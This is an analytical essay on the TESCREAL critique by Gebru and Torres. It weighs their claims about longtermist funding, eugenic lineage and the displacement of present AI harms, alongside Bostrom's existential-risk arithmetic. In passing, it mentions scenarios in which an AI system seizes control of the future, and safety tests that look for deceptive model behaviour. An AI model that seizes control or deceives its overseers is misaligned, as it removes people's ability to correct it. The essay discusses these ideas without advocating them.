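# The TESCREAL critique: does longtermist money set the agenda on AI risk?

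## The seven ideologies and the two research communities

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, (modern) cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined the acronym in 2023. They treat the seven ideologies as one bundle, and argue that the bundle and its rich backers drive the race to build artificial general intelligence. They also argue that both draw attention away from the harms AI does now and toward a speculative risk of human extinction. Opponents reply that the acronym lumps together people who disagree with one another, and that where a belief came from doesn't determine whether it is true.

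### The seven ideologies

Transhumanism is the broadest of the seven. The British biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, and the philosopher Max More gave it its modern sense in 1990. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, More repeats his early definition of it as philosophies of life that seek, through science and technology, to carry "the evolution of intelligent life beyond its currently human form". The organisation Humanity+ accepts the name, and in 2009 its board adopted *The Transhumanist Declaration*, in which Baily, Sandberg and colleagues (1998) hope to overcome aging, involuntary suffering and confinement to planet Earth. The current text also calls for heavy funding to reduce existential risks, but several people have revised it since 1998, so that clause may be a later addition.

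Extropianism began in California in 1988 with the first issue of the magazine *Extropy*. Max More set out the movement's principles. "Extropy", the metaphorical opposite of entropy, is the order, intelligence and drive for improvement in a living thing or an organisation. Extropians want to increase it without limit. They expected technology to bring indefinite lifespans. In 2006 the board of More's Extropy Institute closed the institute and declared its mission essentially complete.

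Singularitarianism developed among American futurists in the 1990s and 2000s. Ozy Brennan, an opponent of the critique, defines singularitarianism in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* as the belief that humans will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future. The inventor Ray Kurzweil called himself a singularitarian in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

Russian thinkers introduced the word "cosmism" around 1900, according to Prisco's *Book Review* (2010), and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel revived it in 2010. *A Cosmist Manifesto* describes a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos. Goertzel prefaces it with ten convictions, including that humans will merge with technology, upload their minds, spread to the stars and eventually resurrect the dead. Prisco, who drafted the list, explains there that "will" expresses an intention, not a prophecy.

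Adherents themselves say that these four labels overlap. Cannon's *Brief Comparison of Cosmism and Transfigurism* (2010) lists Extropian, Singularitarian and Cosmist among the other names that transhumanists give themselves. It also lists anarchist, Buddhist and Mormon, so the overlap alone proves little.

Rationalism here means a community that emerged in the 2000s, centred on blogs and the San Francisco Bay Area, not the school of Descartes and Leibniz. Its members study probability and cognitive bias to form truer beliefs and act on them more effectively. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher, founded its main site, LessWrong, in 2009. Many members regard superintelligent AI as a danger to human survival.

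Effective altruism (EA) developed in the 2000s, with Oxford as one of its centres, and took its name in 2011. Its adherents use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. The philosopher William MacAskill, a leading figure in the movement, accepts the label. The movement's causes include global health and farm animal welfare as well as catastrophic risk, so an effective altruist need not be a longtermist.

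Longtermism is the newest of the seven ideologies. MacAskill and his Oxford colleague Toby Ord coined the word around 2017, and MacAskill uses it for his own position. He defines it as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time. Strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key priority, and much of the argument depends on this difference.

### Why longtermists rank extinction so high

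In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked his readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit saw a greater difference between the two wars than between peace and the first war, because only extinction would prevent all the history that might have followed. He thought most people would judge the opposite.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford and one of the drafters of the transhumanists' declaration, put numbers on the thought. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. Now suppose that somebody can cut the probability of losing all this by one millionth of one percentage point,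 which is 10^-8:

10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 expected lives

So a change in probability too small for anyone to measure is worth a hundred million lives. Bostrom calls this his most conservative estimate, since it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. With both included, his lower bound rises to 10^52 lives. He gives that figure only a 1 per cent chance of being correct and still finds that a cut of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point outweighs a billion lives a hundred billion times over. (His numbers actually multiply out to 10^30 expected lives, not the 10^20 he prints. Nothing in the argument depends on the difference, which gives some idea of how far such figures are from ordinary estimates.)

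Bostrom states his moral assumptions and calls them a simplification. He assumes that lives have positive value and that this value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that it makes no difference when a life takes place, or whether the person already exists or will exist only because of what we choose. His conclusion depends most on this last assumption. A reader who thinks we do no wrong to people who never come to exist can reject the conclusion without disputing any of the numbers.

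Multiplying the value of an outcome by its probability is also an assumption. It makes a tiny chance of saving an enormous number of people equal in value to saving a smaller number for certain. Critics point to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger promises a reward so vast that, by this reasoning, his victim should hand over a wallet despite being almost sure that the promise is false. Some longtermists accept such conclusions. Others reply that they do not need tiny probabilities. Bostrom reports that people who have examined the question typically estimate total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though he concedes that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgment.

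Bostrom's estimate also depends on a less visible assumption about the risk of extinction after this century. The philosopher David Thorstad opens his series on inflated estimates of this kind, *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, with Bostrom's passage. Suppose that humanity faces a 10 per cent risk of extinction in every century, not only this one. If it survives this century, it can expect to last about ten centuries in all, which at the population Bostrom assumes means some 10^10 lives. Cutting this century's risk by 10^-8 is then worth about 100 lives instead of a hundred million. The larger figure requires the risk to fall later below roughly one in ten million per century and stay there. Many longtermists think that the present is unusually dangerous and that a safer period could follow, but the arithmetic doesn't establish this claim about history.

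Bostrom draws a rule from these considerations, which he calls maxipok: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb for impersonal altruism and grants that other moral ends exist. His definition of catastrophe includes permanent stagnation as well as human extinction. He also suggests that permanently losing any chance to transform human biology might itself count, which connects his longtermist argument to transhumanist hopes.

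Even so, a person can fear extinction without accepting any of this. About eight billion people are alive today, so cutting the risk of imminent extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of them in expectation, without counting future generations. This calculation doesn't show whether anyone can achieve a cut that large.

### AGI, extinction risk and present harms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Definitions differ. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An example would be a single system that could handle a law firm's cases, write its software and keep its accounts, all as well as the staff who do these jobs now.

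Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills all humans. The usual scenario begins with an AI system seizing control of the future. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes a passage in which Ord considers this the most plausible existential risk from AI. Extinction would follow if the system used the planet's resources in a way that left nobody alive. Longtermists would also call it an *existential* catastrophe if the system kept people alive but permanently powerless, because humanity would have lost its future potential. Writers on both sides often don't distinguish between the two terms.

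Present harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, exploited data labour, surveillance and pollution. COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, became a standard example in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that it wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black people than for white people. The company behind COMPAS disputed the analysis (Simonite, 2021, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*), so people can disagree about how to measure even a present harm.

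### AI ethics and AI safety

The AI ethics research community formed around cases like these. One of its early centres was an annual workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, which first met in 2014. Its founders worried about institutions using software to help decide who receives a loan or who awaits trial in jail, because the software's errors can change lives. One founder, Moritz Hardt, told Simonite that colleagues at first thought the subject was silly because they believed that humans were biased and algorithms were not.

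Early researchers tried to write mathematical definitions of fairness that a programmer could put into code. Later work audited commercial products and proposed ways to document data and models. Sociologists and anthropologists joined the field, and researchers began to ask whether some systems should exist at all. The workshop helped lead to an academic conference on the same themes, which is still the field's best-known venue. Google and Microsoft were involved early on, sponsoring the workshop in 2016 and hiring prominent people in the field, so AI ethics also has a history of depending on funders with a stake in its work.

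AI safety started earlier and further from the universities. In 2000 Yudkowsky helped to found what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought its concerns to a wider public. The original fear was loss of control, meaning that a system more capable than its makers might pursue aims they did not intend, and they might be unable to correct it. Early researchers had no such system to examine, so they used philosophical argument, mathematical models of ideal agents and surveys of expert opinion. Much of the later work is experimental. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities or deceptive behaviour, look inside neural networks to find what causes their behaviour, and try training methods meant to make models follow human intentions. They publish on LessWrong and its offshoot the Alignment Forum, in reports from AI companies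 and non-profits, and at general machine-learning conferences.

The AI ethics and AI safety communities overlap in people and methods, and pre-release tests of a model's behaviour may be useful to both. They differ over which failures matter most and, usually, over what they blame for them. AI ethics researchers tend to focus on the companies and institutions that use a system, while AI safety researchers focus on the system's own behaviour, though plenty of work fits neither description.

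### Gebru and Torres

Timnit Gebru was born in Ethiopia to an Eritrean family, came to the United States as a refugee and earned a doctorate in computer vision at Stanford. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini, then at MIT, published *Gender Shades*, which showed that commercial programs that classify faces by gender were nearly perfect on white men but highly inaccurate on Black women. She also proposed that engineers document their datasets, as electronics makers issue data sheets for components. She had written in 2016 that she was "not worried about machines taking over the world" but about groupthink and arrogance among the people building AI.

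Gebru joined Google in 2018 and became co-leader of its Ethical AI team. In late 2020 a manager ordered her to retract a paper on the pitfalls of large language models (the systems behind today's chatbots) or remove the Google authors' names. As Simonite tells it, Gebru offered to remove her own name if the company disclosed who had reviewed the paper and set up a more transparent process, and said she would otherwise leave once her team was stable. Google refused and ended her employment at once. Gebru says the company fired her, while Google maintains that she resigned. Jeff Dean, its head of research, called the paper subpar and said its authors had not followed the approval process. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where, according to a profile in Time, she has worked on the industry's reliance on badly paid data workers and on the ideologies of the people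 trying to build AGI.

For about a decade Émile P. Torres identified as a transhumanist, a longtermist and an effective altruist, and published two books on existential threats, one in 2016 and an introduction to the field in 2017. Torres also wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. Torres says the institute ousted them and removed their writing after they turned against its outlook. They later earned a doctorate at Hannover with a thesis on the history and ethics of human extinction, and became one of longtermism's most persistent critics. Torres accepts that technology could end the human species, and in 2022 published an article in the *Washington Post* on how AI might do so by accident.

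## What Gebru and Torres argue, in six claims

Gebru and Torres developed the critique in stages. Torres attacked longtermism as a moral view in 2021, Gebru followed in 2022 with an argument about who pays for AI research, and the history of eugenics became central when the two wrote together. A reader who rejects the historical argument therefore still has to answer the earlier ones.

### The texts from 2021 to 2024

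In late 2020 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on existential risk, told CNBC that climate change would not be an existential risk "unless there's a runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself as it probably did on Venus. Torres opened a 2021 Current Affairs essay, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, with this remark and called it perplexing. Tallinn may well be right on Bostrom's definition of existential risk. But on that definition a disaster can kill millions of people and still rank below anything that threatens humanity's long-term potential, and Torres objects to this ranking. Torres also writes in the essay that longtermists reduce morality to "an abstract numbers game", which gives them a "moral excuse" to play down future atrocities on the scale of the Second World War.

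A second essay, Torres's *Against longtermism* in the magazine Aeon, made the charge more widely known. Torres writes as a former believer and calls longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Torres argues that people who put humanity's supposed potential above everything else may accept greater danger to people who actually exist. Defenders of longtermism complained that Torres quoted selectively. Torres quotes Bostrom as making the reduction of existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", but leaves out the start of his sentence, "For standard utilitarians". Without those words, Bostrom seems to be advising everybody rather than describing what one moral theory implies.

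Gebru discusses the funding of AI safety in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, which appeared on 30 November 2022, a few weeks after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest funders. Gebru names him among the billionaires who had committed significant funds to preventing an AI apocalypse, along with Elon Musk, Vitalik Buterin, Ben Delo, Jaan Tallinn, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz. Her central claim is that "research priorities follow the funding". She concludes that the money has pushed the field, in the name of safety, toward large general models that harm marginalised people. The article criticises effective altruism and predates the acronym TESCREAL.

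Eugenics became prominent in the critique in 2023. In January, Torres (2023) began *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, a series for the website Truthdig, with an email that Bostrom wrote in 1996 as a 23-year-old graduate student. Torres argued that scientific racism partly fuels longtermism. The series ended in June with *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (2023), where Torres explained that "TESCREAL" came from an unpublished paper written with Gebru. By then Gebru was using the word often on social media, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

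That paper came out in April 2024 in the online journal First Monday, with the subtitle "Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence". According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres read what leading figures in the push for AGI had written, gathered investigative reporting on projects and financial ties, and drew on existing histories of eugenics and transhumanism. These methods are good for tracing connections between people, but much weaker for showing how common an attitude is or what researchers would have done without a grant. Parts of the critique depend on showing both.

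### The six claims

Gebru and Torres do not number their claims. Split into parts that a reader can check one at a time, the critique comes to this:

- Grouping: the seven ideologies form one bundle.
- Lineage: the bundle descends from eugenics and keeps its attitudes.
- Money: adherents of the bundle fund both the building of AGI and AI safety.
- Steering: their money changes what researchers study and what governments regulate.
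- Displacement: present harms lose attention as a result.
- Discounting: warnings of extinction therefore deserve less belief, or less priority.

### Grouping and lineage

Torres uses "bundle" in a weaker and a stronger sense. In the transcript of a public conversation, Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres recalls that the acronym began as an abbreviation, because listing every affiliation after every name had made the paper unmanageable. The example is Bostrom, who is a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement in the 1990s, expects the singularity, has close ties to rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. His Oxford institute shared offices for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Later in the conversation Torres calls the bundle "a cohesive entity" that reaches from the late 1980s to the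 present. This stronger claim is the one to test, because it could be false, while the choice of an abbreviation is only a matter of convenience.

According to Jaiswal, the First Monday paper attributes four shared properties to the bundle: common roots and overlapping communities, a belief in a coming utopia or apocalypse, discriminatory attitudes, and influence through rich supporters. Other claims on the list cover the roots, the attitudes and the supporters. The claim that these ideologies belong together therefore rests on their overlapping communities and shared beliefs about the future.

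Bostrom is about the most favourable example for the claim that the communities share members. Leading figures with several affiliations will always make a field look tightly knit, and a survey of ordinary members could show less overlap. Evidence that most effective altruists have no interest in becoming posthuman or settling the galaxy would count against grouping the seven communities together. So would evidence that the communities overlap no more than other neighbouring communities in the same cities and professions.

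The picture of the future is harder to test, because Gebru and Torres allow for much disagreement within it. Torres describes two schools inside the bundle: accelerationists, who think AGI is unlikely to kill everybody, and "doomers", who think it probably will. Both schools hope for a future of digital minds, space settlement and immortality. So on this account, a quarrel over whether anybody should build AGI soon doesn't count against the bundle, although it's the most important practical question these people face. That is defensible, since socialists who disagree about revolution are all still socialists. But the argument then depends on members actually sharing the hope, and in the Truthdig conversation both Gebru and Torres qualify that claim. Gebru divides the acronym in two and says that the last three ideologies, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, need not be transhumanist,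 though longtermists strike her as very close to it. She finds in all seven a habit of maximising some measure of utility. Torres adds that a person can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. If members need neither transhumanism nor utilitarianism, then people and institutions hold the bundle together more than any doctrine does.

The lineage claim has two parts, one about descent and one about attitudes. Gebru and Torres trace the descent from Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who coined "eugenics" in 1883 for a project of improving the human stock by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. They call this the first wave. The second wave came late in the twentieth century, when new technology promised to alter individuals within one generation, by their own choice. Transhumanism connects the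 two waves. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word, was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to Globaia's guide to the paper. Torres says that eugenicists who hoped to perfect humanity went on to ask why they should stop there.

The line of descent runs through transhumanism, so it includes the other ideologies only to the extent that they also came from transhumanism. Effective altruism is the doubtful case, because its organisers in Oxford started with global poverty, as the same guide notes. If transhumanists joined or influenced the movement only later, it has a different ancestry. A historian could settle this from early documents. The answer would not affect the descent of extropianism, since extropians were transhumanists from the start.

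Gebru and Torres contend that the discriminatory attitudes of the first wave are "pervasive" in the community. They cite statements by leading figures, a preoccupation with IQ, and approving references to Charles Murray, whom they associate with scientific racism. The strongest evidence may be an account from Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, which Globaia repeats. She described an internal metric for rating people, under which a candidate with an IQ of 100 would have lost points. If her description is accurate, the metric is evidence of how an organisation worked, so it carries more weight than one person's old email. But "pervasive" is a claim about how common the views are, and a collection of quotations can't establish that, however shocking they are. A survey finding that adherents held such views no more often than other graduates or technology workers would count against this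 half of the claim.

### Money and steering

The claim about money is the best documented. Musk, Thiel and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI when they founded it in 2015. Former OpenAI vice-presidents founded Anthropic as an "AI safety and research company", and by Gebru's count in Wired it raised $704 million in 2021, most of it from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried. Anthropic suits her argument better than OpenAI because it is both a company that builds large models and an organisation devoted to AI safety, so a reader can't separate the funding of one from the funding of the other.

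The claim is weakest in its use of the word "adherents". Jaiswal reports that the paper's list covers people who subscribe to the ideologies "and/or their techno-utopian vision of the future", and that these people have together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle. Because of the "or", an investor who merely expects AI to make the world rich may count as an adherent. The claim would be much weaker if most of the money for AGI came from companies seeking ordinary profits. Gebru partly supports this possibility in Truthdig, where she says that Microsoft had in effect bought OpenAI. Even then, a weaker claim would hold, namely that believers paid for the early years and commercial investors took over once the technology worked.

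The claim that donors steer the field is about cause, so a list of donors isn't enough to support it. In Wired, Gebru offers several signs of steering. A safety workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, advertised $100,000 in best-paper prizes and named Bankman-Fried's charity as its sponsor. She had not seen that much prize money in any academic discipline. Effective altruists also funded recruiting on university campuses, and their student chapters wrote AI safety courses at places such as Stanford. In the Truthdig conversation, she recalls that ten years earlier people in the field laughed at Musk's talk of AI as a devil, and a researcher could avoid people who thought like him. By 2023 she found them at the forefront of funding and impossible to avoid.

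This evidence shows that donors tried to change the field and that Gebru saw it change, but not that the donors caused the change. That claim would be doubtful if the researchers who took the money had already been working on the same questions, or if others without such funding took up those questions just as fast. It is also consistent to accept Gebru's account of the harms and reject her claim that funders co-opted safety research, as one commenter did on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a member had reposted the Wired article.

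A smaller case comes closer to showing that money was diverted. Lesan AI is a start-up that builds machine translation for Ethiopian languages. According to Globaia's account of the paper, its chief technology officer said that investors walked away because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made his company obsolete, although the large models perform poorly in those languages. If he is right, the pursuit of general systems deprived a useful, specific one of funding. But these investors acted on a mistaken belief about the market, which they could hold without caring about the far future. The case is better evidence that the AGI race diverts resources than that longtermist donors do.

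Gebru and Torres give less support for the claim that longtermists steer government. Torres worries about longtermists who shape policy at the United Nations. Gebru points to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI development, and to OpenAI, which asked the US Congress for regulation and then talked of leaving the European Union over its regulation. Commercial self-interest explains OpenAI's behavior at least as well as ideology does. To test the claim, one would need to know which rules officials were considering before the funded advisers arrived, and whether the advisers changed them.

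### Displacement and discounting

Gebru gives an example of displacement involving her own work. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 and began to warn about AI, was asked on CNN about her concerns over language models, he said, in her paraphrase in Truthdig, that they were minuscule compared with his. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, was asked about harms such as biometric surveillance. He replied that once humans are extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter", in words that Globaia quotes from the paper. Torres connects such answers to Bostrom, who called the worst disasters of the twentieth century "mere ripples" on a great sea of life.

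The examples show people ranking extinction above present harms, but displacement requires present harms to lose attention or funding. Newspapers, legislators and funders might give more attention to both subjects, even if every longtermist ranked them as Tegmark does. If attention to discrimination, surveillance and data labour held steady or rose while extinction warnings spread, that would be evidence against the claim, though not conclusive, because attention might have grown more without the warnings.

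The First Monday paper also has a version of this argument about accountability, in which companies that build AGI can "describe themselves as 'AI safety' organizations", as Jaiswal quotes it, while they release unsafe products and gather power. The example is data labour. In 2023 Time reported that workers in Kenya earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. This version requires only that a reputation for safety earns a company gentler treatment, not that the supply of public attention is fixed. Researchers could test it by comparing how regulators and journalists handle similar conduct at companies with and without that reputation.

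Gebru and Torres seem to differ on discounting. Gebru disputes the belief, telling her audience in Truthdig not to "buy into this super intelligence hype" and comparing the movement to a secular religion. Torres takes extinction seriously but mostly disputes the priority, and supports long-term thinking as distinct from longtermism. Torres also gives three reasons for having left the movement. Scholars who were not white men had shown Torres other ways of thinking about the future. The arguments in population ethics, the branch of philosophy about how many people there should be, had turned out weaker than expected. And the history of violent utopian movements suggested that a promise of utopia is dangerous when people think the end justifies the means. These are reasons to doubt a moral theory or fear its influence, but they don't bear on how likely AI is to kill people.

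Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another founder of modern neural networks, are hard to reconcile with the belief version. Gebru concedes that neither belonged to the bundle when he built his reputation. She attributes Bengio's change of mind to a conversation with Tegmark, and mentions that Hinton's former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI. She may be right about how they came to the question, but whether they have answered it correctly depends on their arguments, and sound evidence of danger from AI systems would be a reason not to discount whoever produced it. To answer the priority version, a critic of Gebru and Torres would instead have to show that work on extinction takes little from people alive now, or that the danger to them is large enough to justify what the work takes.

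### How the claims depend on one another

A critic can give up the lineage claim and keep most of the others. The steering claim depends on the money claim, but not on what Galton believed. The money claim requires grouping the donors only when someone adds their gifts into a single total, which gives the impression of a single will behind it. An investigator could ask what Thiel's gifts and Moskovitz's gifts each changed without deciding whether the two men share an ideology.

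The lineage claim depends more heavily on the grouping claim, since the eugenic ancestry of transhumanism reflects on effective altruists only if the two belong together. The displacement claim depends on none of the others. Longtermist money could draw attention away from present harms, but the same could happen with no donor involved if companies talk about extinction because it makes their products sound powerful, or if journalists prefer the subject because people read about it. Donors might also steer young researchers into AI safety without taking any from AI ethics, if those researchers would otherwise have gone into finance.

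Discounting, the sixth claim, depends on the most assumptions, so a reader can accept the first five claims and still reject it. To convince a reader that extinction is less likely, Gebru and Torres need lineage or steering, plus the assumption that the way people came to hold the view makes it unreliable. To convince a reader that extinction deserves lower priority, they need displacement, plus the judgment that the harms now losing attention matter more.

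### The argument about undefined systems

One argument in the First Monday paper doesn't depend on this history. Engineers test a product against a specification, which states what the product is for, the conditions it must work in and which failures are unacceptable. If a program detects one disease in one crop, a tester can photograph healthy and diseased leaves, count the program's mistakes and warn farmers not to use it on other plants. If a system is offered for any task, the tester has no list of things to check and can't say when the testing is finished. Gebru and Torres conclude that "one cannot design appropriate tests" to determine what people should and should not use such a system for, and describe such systems as "unscoped and thus unsafe". They ask researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. Jaiswal quotes all three phrases.

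Their example is Galactica, a language model that Meta released in November 2022 and advertised as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems, write scientific code and annotate molecules. Meta took down the public demo after three days because users had got the model to produce encyclopedia entries and research papers on subjects such as the benefits of eating crushed glass. A second difficulty is that a general system needs so much training data that its builders are less likely to document it or even know what it contains. LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images that developers used to train popular image generators, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found child sexual abuse material in it, as Globaia recounts.

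"Undefined" has two meanings here. First, people disagree about what the term AGI means. OpenAI defines it by economically valuable work, whereas the entrepreneur Peter Voss, quoted in Globaia, defines it by the abilities of a smart, well-educated human. The field could fix that quickly by choosing one definition. Second, the product would still have no defined job, because "most economically valuable work" covers thousands of jobs, each with its own ways to go wrong. The engineering argument is about this second problem, so better definitions of AGI don't answer it.

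A stronger reply is that developers and outside testers now evaluate general models one capability at a time. They choose an ability that could do damage, such as breaking into computer networks or helping somebody make a pathogen. They write tasks that test it, measure how often the model succeeds, and decide in advance what success rate would require stricter safeguards. Each test has a clear subject and a result that others can try to reproduce, so general models can be tested for at least some abilities.

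This reply answers only part of the argument. A capability test covers a danger that somebody has already thought of, and users find uses that nobody listed. When a model fails to do something in a test, the testers may also simply not have found the right way to ask. In *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, Rauh, Marchal and colleagues reviewed the methods and tools for evaluating the known risks of such systems and found gaps even there. They worked at Google DeepMind, which builds general models, so the criticism comes from inside the industry.

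Testing what a model can do is also different from testing what it is fit for. A test might show that a model can't design a weapon without showing whether a hospital should let it summarise patients' records. The hospital can test that itself, because it has a defined job in mind. In practice, then, some of the testing that Gebru and Torres want from the maker passes to whoever deploys the system. For decades, computer manufacturers have checked that their machines are safe to run, while the companies that write medical software for them have checked the software. This arrangement suits a hospital with technical staff, but it does little for a teenager who asks a chatbot for advice about depression, because nobody between the maker and the user defines the job.

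It is hard to dispute that passing a set of capability tests doesn't make a system safe for uses nobody tested, but the argument goes too far when it concludes that general systems are untestable and therefore unsafe. The narrower claim also has support from some writers who fear extinction, whom Gebru and Torres would count among the doomers. These writers want to halt the development of autonomous, general systems that exceed human ability and build powerful tools instead, which is close to what the First Monday paper recommends.

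### Who uses the critique now

Blili-Hamelin and 15 co-authors argued for specific goals in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025). ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published it as a position paper, a format for arguments about where the field should go. They ask AI researchers to stop organising their work around AGI, and a reader can agree without holding any view on eugenics or Moskovitz's donations. Of everything in the critique, this is closest to the engineering argument, though Blili-Hamelin and colleagues discuss how a field should choose its aims, while Gebru and Torres ask how to test a product.

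Some organisations that work on AI policy now use the displacement claim. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), published by AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies automated decisions, observes that talk of extinction can seem neutral because hardly anyone disagrees about wanting humanity to survive. Such talk then directs attention to "imagined catastrophes with large hypothetical numbers" and away from immediate effects that are harder to count. It also lets officials avoid the trade-offs that democracies have to argue about, such as who should bear the consequences of a system's mistakes. This mechanism is more precise than the one in the 2022 article, and it would operate even if every grant for AI safety stopped.

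The AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, also adopts the displacement claim and applies it to governments. Its *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of AGI gives them an excuse not to act on what AI is doing now. Gebru and Torres look for an ideology behind that promise, while AI Now stresses commerce. It cites the agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, which reportedly treats AGI as reached when AI can generate $100 billion in profits, and describes today's consumer chatbots as brilliant marketing for the larger promise. This amounts to a steering claim in which profit sets the direction. If AI Now is right about the motive, present harms may be losing attention much as Gebru and Torres fear, but cutting off longtermist donations would do little to help.

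## Checking whether the seven ideologies form one movement

Gebru and Torres trace the AGI race to a shared ideology rather than to commerce, so their argument depends on the seven ideologies belonging together. They give four reasons for grouping them: common origins, overlapping members, a shared picture of the future, and individuals such as Bostrom who fit several of the labels.

### Ancestry, membership and the shared picture

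The acronym lists the ideologies roughly from oldest to newest. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres considers transhumanism the core of the bundle and also finds it in extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism. Yudkowsky's career connects extropianism, singularitarianism and rationalism. He took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s, wrote in 2000 that the singularity was good and that people should help bring it about, and founded LessWrong in 2009. Effective altruism is harder to place. According to the same article, it arose "in tandem" with rationalism, which suggests that neither grew out of the other, and longtermism later grew out of effective altruism.

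Critics can find awkward intellectual ancestors for almost any group, including Gebru and Torres. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their talk of millenarianism, the expectation of a coming perfect age, to theological arguments of the early and middle twentieth century about determinism and Christian hopes for a golden age on earth. Even if this genealogy is right, Gebru and Torres would not belong to a movement with those theologians, whom they may never have read. Ancestry supports a grouping only when people in the later group still hold the earlier beliefs or work with people who do.

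The overlap among leaders is easier to check. Globaia lists 18 leading figures by ideology, following the affiliations in the First Monday paper, and 13 of them appear under only one. Bostrom appears under four (transhumanism, extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism), Yudkowsky under three, and MacAskill, More and Ord under two each. Yudkowsky and More link transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism and rationalism, while MacAskill and Ord link effective altruism to longtermism. Only Bostrom connects these two groups. Cosmism is not connected to either, because Goertzel, the only cosmist listed, appears under no other ideology.

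Organisations close most of that gap. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute appears under singularitarianism, rationalism and longtermism. Goertzel also took part in the extropian movement, although he appears only under cosmism in the list of figures. So the leaders do form a network, but much of it depends on a few people and institutions.

Ozy Brennan's essay in Asterisk is the best-known attack on the acronym, but it supports Gebru and Torres on the shared picture of the future. Brennan grants that Yudkowsky and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, that this future will soon become very strange, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about nearly everything but would seem to a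 medieval peasant to share a belief in elections, free criticism of rulers and equal laws. An outsider would need the phrase "liberal democracy" to follow their arguments, and "TESCREAL" can help in the same way.

The comparison is generous to Gebru and Torres, but it also limits what they can claim. Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections, but people don't consider them one movement or hold either party responsible for the other's laws.

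### Who counts as a member

Some people the acronym covers don't recognise themselves in it. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said on a podcast in December 2024 that he had "never in my life met a cosmist" but was apparently great friends with them. He is well placed to notice cosmists if there are many, and Globaia's list has only one. Cosmist ideas are more common than the name, since plenty of transhumanists also hope to upload minds and settle space. Brennan calls cosmism a near-synonym of extropianism. Gebru and Torres could drop cosmism and lose very little of their argument, but they could then no longer count it as a separate tradition that independently supports the bundle.

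Danyl McLauchlan, a New Zealand politics writer, raised a more serious difficulty on Radio New Zealand in July 2024. He said that some people in these groups do want to engineer superhumans, but that effective altruists generally want to help the poor and are astounded to find themselves described as part of a malevolent eugenics conspiracy. Their surprise bears on whether they share the beliefs that Gebru and Torres ascribe to the bundle, but it isn't evidence about the movement's history, since people often know little about where their ideas came from.

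In a list of frequently asked questions that appeared around the time of Brennan's essay, Torres denied ever having claimed that everyone who identifies with one or more of the letters in TESCREAL is a TESCREAList. Torres does not count effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare and have no interest in AGI or longtermism.

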